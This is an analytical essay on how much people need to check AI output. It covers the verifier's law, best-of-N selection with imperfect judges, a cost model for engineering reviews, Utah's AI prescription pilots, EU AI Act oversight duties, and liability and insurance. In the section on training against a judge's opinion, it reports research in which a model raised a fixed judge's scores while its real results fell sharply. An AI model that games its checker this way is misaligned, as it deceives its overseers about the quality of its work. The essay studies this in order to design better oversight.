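How long each field needs people to take responsibility depends more on rules than on what AI can do. Legislatures will probably keep this job longest, since ending it would take a constitutional change in many countries. Medicines and large structures come next. Lawmakers could let manufacturers and insurers take more of the responsibility for standard products, but they will be slower to do so when a mistake can kill. Doctors could lose the job sooner if hospitals or software companies accepted liability for AI's readings,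 and lawyers could lose it sooner if courts accepted filings that no lawyer had signed. Companies already answer for a great deal of software and AI research that no person has read closely. New regulation could make a named person responsible for that work, and the job would then last longer than now seems likely. Mathematics will need people in this role for the shortest time because nobody has to sign a proof before others can use it, though a journal or prize committee could demand that somebody vouch for it.

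Court filings therefore rank near the bottom for how long people will be needed to find errors, but higher for how long people will be needed to take responsibility. Lawyers may still have to sign briefs long after they are no longer needed to check the citations.

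## What uneven capabilities mean for oversight and deployment

AI systems have an *uneven capability profile*, meaning that they exceed experts at some tasks and fall short at others, including tasks that look similar. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and has also cited court cases that never happened. A law firm can reasonably assume that a new lawyer who can explain a difficult ruling can also look up whether a ruling exists, but such assumptions often fail with AI. Whoever deploys an AI system therefore has to decide separately for each kind of work how closely people should check the output.

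### Why AI is good at what is easy to check

Companies train many of their best models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This requires some way of scoring attempts, which is the main reason for Wei's "verifier's law". Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train for:

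1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the true quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps building on the best ones, has worked on puzzles with all five properties. One puzzle is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides one unit long. A program can instantly confirm that the 11 fit without overlapping, and an outer side of 3.93 units is clearly better than one of 3.94. The toll bill for the footbridge is at the other extreme. Commuters and taxpayers disagree about what a good toll is, the effects take years to appear, the state can't try a thousand tolls at once, and a recession could hide the toll's effects.

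Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with these five properties within a few years. He notes that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and that virtually all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he thinks a benchmark without those four would be unlikely to become popular. AI's success on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks that nobody has found a good way to score.

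If the law holds even roughly, AI will tend to be most reliable where people least need to check it. The check used to train a model is often still available to its users, as Lean is for proofs. Legislation and open-ended research have no such check, either during training or afterwards. A legislature that trusts an AI with a bill because it excels at proofs is relying on a different skill, one that was much harder for its developers to train.

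### Training on a judge's opinion

Developers can still train a model on tasks without a good check by having people or another AI rate its attempts. But training then rewards whatever looks right to the judge, whether or not it is right. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) calculate how much worse the results are with a mediocre judge in a simple case called *best-of-N*. In this case, an AI produces N candidates and the judge picks the one it scores highest.

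They measure both the score and the true quality in standard deviations above the average candidate, and write ρ for the correlation between the two. If both follow a bell curve, a candidate's expected quality is ρ times its score, so

expected quality of the winner = ρ × expected top score.

When a perfect checker picks the best of 4,096 candidates, its choice is on average about 3.6 standard deviations better than the mean candidate. If the correlation (ρ) between the checker's scores and true quality is 0.5 instead of 1, the candidate it picks is only about 1.8 standard deviations better, which a perfect checker could match by choosing from about 18 candidates. In a simulation, a checker with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2 per cent of the perfect checker's gain.

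In this model, a mediocre checker wastes effort but still improves the result. A checker can do worse when some candidates happen to exploit a flaw in how it judges. Reddy and Karmakar generated short programs that were supposed to reproduce the results of a hidden one. When a checker ran the programs and picked the best of 2,048, the winner got 83 per cent of the results right on average, against 8 per cent for a program picked at random. Another checker judged only surface features, such as which instructions a program contained. Its winners were most accurate with about 512 candidates and got only 10 per cent right with 2,048, although the scores it gave them kept rising. None of the programs was designed to fool the checker, but a larger pool was more likely to include a bad program that scored well.

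The halving is an illustration, not a general rule. In a larger test with made-up programs, a checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32 per cent of the perfect checker's gain, and the quality of the programs it picked levelled off instead of falling. AI judges of real code achieved 74 per cent with 32 candidates, despite a correlation of only about 0.12. A stronger AI judge held up better than a weaker one as the number of candidates grew.

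This pressure acts repeatedly during training. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed judge, the judge's scores rose while the model's results on real tests fell by 90 per cent. When they updated the judge with real test results for a tenth of the work, the model's results were six times as good as with the fixed judge. A fairly small amount of ground truth may therefore help a lot, and producing it could be a better use of experts' time than rating how convincing an answer looks.

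For someone reviewing the toll bill, a quick read is the check most likely to fail, because a model that learned from reviewers' ratings has been trained to pass quick reads. But such training doesn't have to make work harder to check. Reddy and Karmakar cite a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which models learned to convince a weaker checker, and their reasoning became easier for people to check.

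### Skill at tasks that nobody can score

AI has also become good at some work that no program can grade reliably. No test can determine whether a translation captures the tone of a letter, yet the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says AI had almost reached human level at translation nearly a decade ago (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). Models could learn from an enormous number of existing human translations. Skill can also carry over from scored tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents found training methods by raising benchmark scores, and those methods also improved the model on tests the agents had never seen, though these tests were scored too. The evaluations that AI designed for METR had no such scores and have also improved, though none was useful yet.

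Narayanan still thinks AI is much better at tasks that a program can check. His main example of a weakness is creativity. He thinks AI is weak there partly because nobody knows how to test creativity, which also makes the weakness hard to prove.

AI checkers would help most if models could recognise good work that they can't produce. They often can for simple facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure, and they kept this ability longer when training moved on to other subjects. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores.

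In the same study, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer. The models then gave that answer to an open question, but accepted both the new and the old one when asked to check. Nothing in the training had indicated that the old answer was now wrong. An AI that reviews bridge designs from memory might likewise accept a load limit that the building code no longer allows, though giving it the current code should help. Recognising a fact is much simpler than judging whether a research result matters, so these experiments provide little evidence about AI reviewers of research.

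Even when an AI is good at a task on average, people need to know how its failures are distributed. Suppose it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If it always succeeds at seven kinds of task and always fails at three, a company can hand over the seven. If it fails unpredictably in three of every ten attempts at each kind, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan says the agent benchmarks his team looked at don't distinguish these cases. His team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically, while their reliability, which includes consistency and detecting their own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

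He concludes that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without a person. An AI that drafts bills is general-purpose and does high-stakes work, so a person has to stay involved. This rule of thumb doesn't specify how much the person should check.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an engineering firm uses AI to design small bridges and is deciding whether to have an engineer review each design. The AI makes a serious error in a share e of designs, and the engineer catches a share d of those errors. Each error that gets through costs L. The engineer also wrongly overturns a share f of the good designs, at a cost of K each, and every review costs c. The review saves e·d·L on average, so it pays if

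e·d·L > (1 − e)·f·K + c.

Let the engineer catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of good designs. A wrongly overturned design costs $50,000, a review costs $5,000, and an error that gets through costs $1 million unless the table gives another figure:

| Situation | Average saving | Average cost | Does the review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 5% of designs | $30,000 | $5,950 | Yes |
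| AI wrong in 5%, but the engineer catches only 10% of errors | $5,000 | $5,950 | No |
| AI wrong in 0.1% | $600 | $5,999 | No |
| AI wrong in 0.1%, and a missed error costs $10 million | $6,000 | $5,999 | Only just |

With these invented figures and a loss of $1 million, the review costs more than it saves if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 1 per cent of designs. It also costs more than it saves if the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of designs but the engineer catches only one error in ten. In that case the firm should improve the review or stop using the AI for this work, since accepting the designs unchecked would cost an average of $50,000 per design.

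The firm probably doesn't know the error rate, e. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 designs without an error to show that fewer than 0.1 per cent are wrong, and a firm that designs small bridges may never produce that many. Many people would also refuse to put a price on a collapse that could kill someone. The formula is still useful to them because it shows that a larger loss, L, makes review worthwhile at a lower error rate.

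Reviewing only the riskiest designs can be better than reviewing all or none. Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.1 per cent of designs, and a program can pick out a 2 per cent subset that contains half the errors. The error rate in that subset is 2.5 per cent, so reviewing one of these designs saves $15,000 on average and costs $5,975. This works only if the AI or the program can tell which designs are doubtful. If an automatic checker already catches most errors, d should count only the errors that the engineer finds and the checker misses.

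### Utah's prescription pilots

An organisation can also approve an AI for a defined job and then check a sample of its work. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle them, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

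In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The AI reads a patient's prescription history, asks about matters such as side effects, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. If all 250 were right, the state could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1.2 per cent of the AI's renewals in that class were wrong.

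TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal for about 720 and passed the other 280 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They thought the AI had been too cautious with about 87 of the 280 requests it passed on.

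Those 65 may not have been mistakes, since many of the patients might have been fine without another test. A doctor's agreement also doesn't prove that a renewal was safe, because the doctors judged the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new heart problem, they might not have known about one. To find such errors, a doctor would have to interview some of the patients separately.

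The move to unsupervised renewals has been slower than the launch suggested. In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that nobody had told it about the agreement beforehand. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that they were still doing so in October. The state has kept the programme but dropped two drugs. So the results published so far show how often doctors agree with the AI, but not what happens without a doctor's review.

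On 5 October a second company, Nolla Health, began offering prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Its AI goes further than Doctronic's, because it can prescribe a medicine the patient has never had. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the checks will shrink:

| Patients | What a doctor reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
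| First 100 | Every prescription | Before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Weekly, after it goes out |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions | Monthly |

Acne creams suit this approach because the likeliest side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop using them. A review a week later would be much less useful for a drug that can stop the heart. If Nolla writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, a doctor may see 100 of them in the final stage. If 1 per cent of all the prescriptions are wrong, the sample has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one error. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 10 per cent. Even for creams, then, the checks would soon reveal a sharp decline in quality but could miss a rare and serious mistake for months.

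The choice of prescriptions the doctor sees also matters. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, an automatic checker learned more from 300 corrections of outputs it had rated highly than from 3,000 corrections of random ones. The advantage disappeared with real code, where the checker was very weak. A regulator would still need some random checks, because a sample of suspicious prescriptions doesn't show how often ordinary ones are wrong.

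Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an approved tool without the scrutiny it faced at first. Utah has tightened some conditions since the Doctronic launch. A doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, and two other new pilots need written approval before they reduce human oversight. The state has also brought in outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. It would make sense to return a pilot to its first stage after a major change to the AI.

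### Article 14 and the people it relies on

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that read medical scans, rank job applicants or help judges research the law, but not systems that draft bills for a parliament. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When an AI identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image, two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

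Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before then. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems for ranking job applicants fall under the 2027 date, and AI in products such as medical devices under the 2028 date.

Critics argue that such rules can make people responsible for checks they can't carry out. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. Agencies can then use a faulty algorithm and blame the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the company and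 its technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job of watching the car, but people are known to be bad at watching a machine that seldom needs them to intervene.

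Nolla's pilot could create a similar problem. Each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. In the final stage, most patients will get prescriptions that no doctor has reviewed. Blaming the named clinician for an error in one of these would be unfair unless she had the power to stop the service and enough information to know when she should.

The criticism is strongest against rules that require only that a person be present. Article 14 goes further by requiring effective oversight, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. To get this evidence, regulators could require companies to plant errors in routine work and report how many the overseers find at their normal pace. A hospital whose radiologists caught one planted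 error in ten would then have to change the procedure, because adding a signature would no longer satisfy the rule.

### Competition, liability and insurance

A firm may skip reviews that would benefit everyone because it doesn't bear the whole loss from an error. If the engineering firm has to pay only a tenth of the $1 million that an error costs, reviewing a design with a 5 per cent error rate saves the firm $3,000 on average but costs it $5,950. A competitor that skips reviews can also charge less and deliver sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how this can become a "race to the bottom", in which careful companies and countries lower their standards to keep up with reckless ones. In the economic model of Catalini and colleagues, such unchecked work falls in the runaway risk zone.

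If a court holds the firm liable for the full $1 million, reviewing the designs is worthwhile again, and its competitors face the same costs. The law doesn't need to prescribe how firms check their designs, so a firm can switch to a better AI checker as soon as one exists.

But a company worth $2 million can't pay $50 million in damages. Some harms appear decades later, when the company may no longer exist, and victims may be unable to prove whether the AI's developer, the firm or the engineer was at fault. Mello found Utah's agreement with Doctronic unclear about the company's accountability if errors injure patients. Liability does even less to improve laws, because legislators generally don't have to pay for the damage a bad statute causes.

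Compulsory insurance would help when a company is too small to pay damages. It could also reward careful checking. An insurer that covers the full $1 million should expect to pay $50,000 for each unreviewed design and $20,000 for each reviewed one, so it can take up to $30,000 off the premium for a review that costs the firm about $6,000. An insurer with hundreds of clients may also learn an AI's failure rate long before any one client does. Doctronic already has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

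Insurers have no history of claims for a new model, so they may charge too little or refuse to cover it. They also rely on few clients having accidents in the same year. If a thousand engineering firms use the same AI, one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once. A firm with cheap insurance also has less reason to be careful if its premium doesn't depend on how it checks the AI's work.

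Liability can also keep people checking for too long. A clinic might have a doctor sign every prescription renewal because its lawyers want it, even once her reviews delay good prescriptions more often than they stop bad ones. Liability and insurance will probably work best for errors that are frequent and soon noticed, such as a wrong dose or a payroll mistake. To guard against rare disasters, such as a dam collapse, someone with the power to reject the design should have to approve it beforehand.

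### Which decisions can wait for better AI

Someone might object that most of these arrangements are a waste of effort because much better AI checkers are coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a general form of this argument, which holds that people should concentrate on making superintelligent AI do what they intend and then leave their other problems to it. They agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, it makes little sense to spend more on searching for drug candidates by hand. Some checking can wait too. Leaving many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts unread until AI reviewers improve would do little harm, as long as nobody relies on those manuscripts in the meantime.

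Other decisions can't wait for better models. A company about to release a model can't ask one that doesn't exist yet whether the release is safe. Early rules can also set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last major international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Utah's rules could spread too, since Doctronic's founders have been talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

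New institutions take years to set up, and people take years to train. If hospitals stop training radiologists because they expect AI to replace them, they can't quickly get experienced ones back when the AI turns out to need checking. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources that superintelligence makes available than a 20 per cent chance of getting them all. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. AI companies might likewise be more willing to accept strict liability before they know whose model will cause the first disaster.

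How urgent this is depends on how fast AI changes the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Because people and institutions would not speed up to match, they compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Narayanan expects organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, which would leave much more time to learn from pilots like Utah's.

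Rules made early can also be wrong and hard to remove. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months. A permanent requirement that a doctor sign every prescription renewal might have survived long after it stopped helping patients. A legislature could put a similar time limit on a rule requiring human review, and have someone independent of the AI companies measure how many errors the reviewers catch before it votes on renewing the rule.
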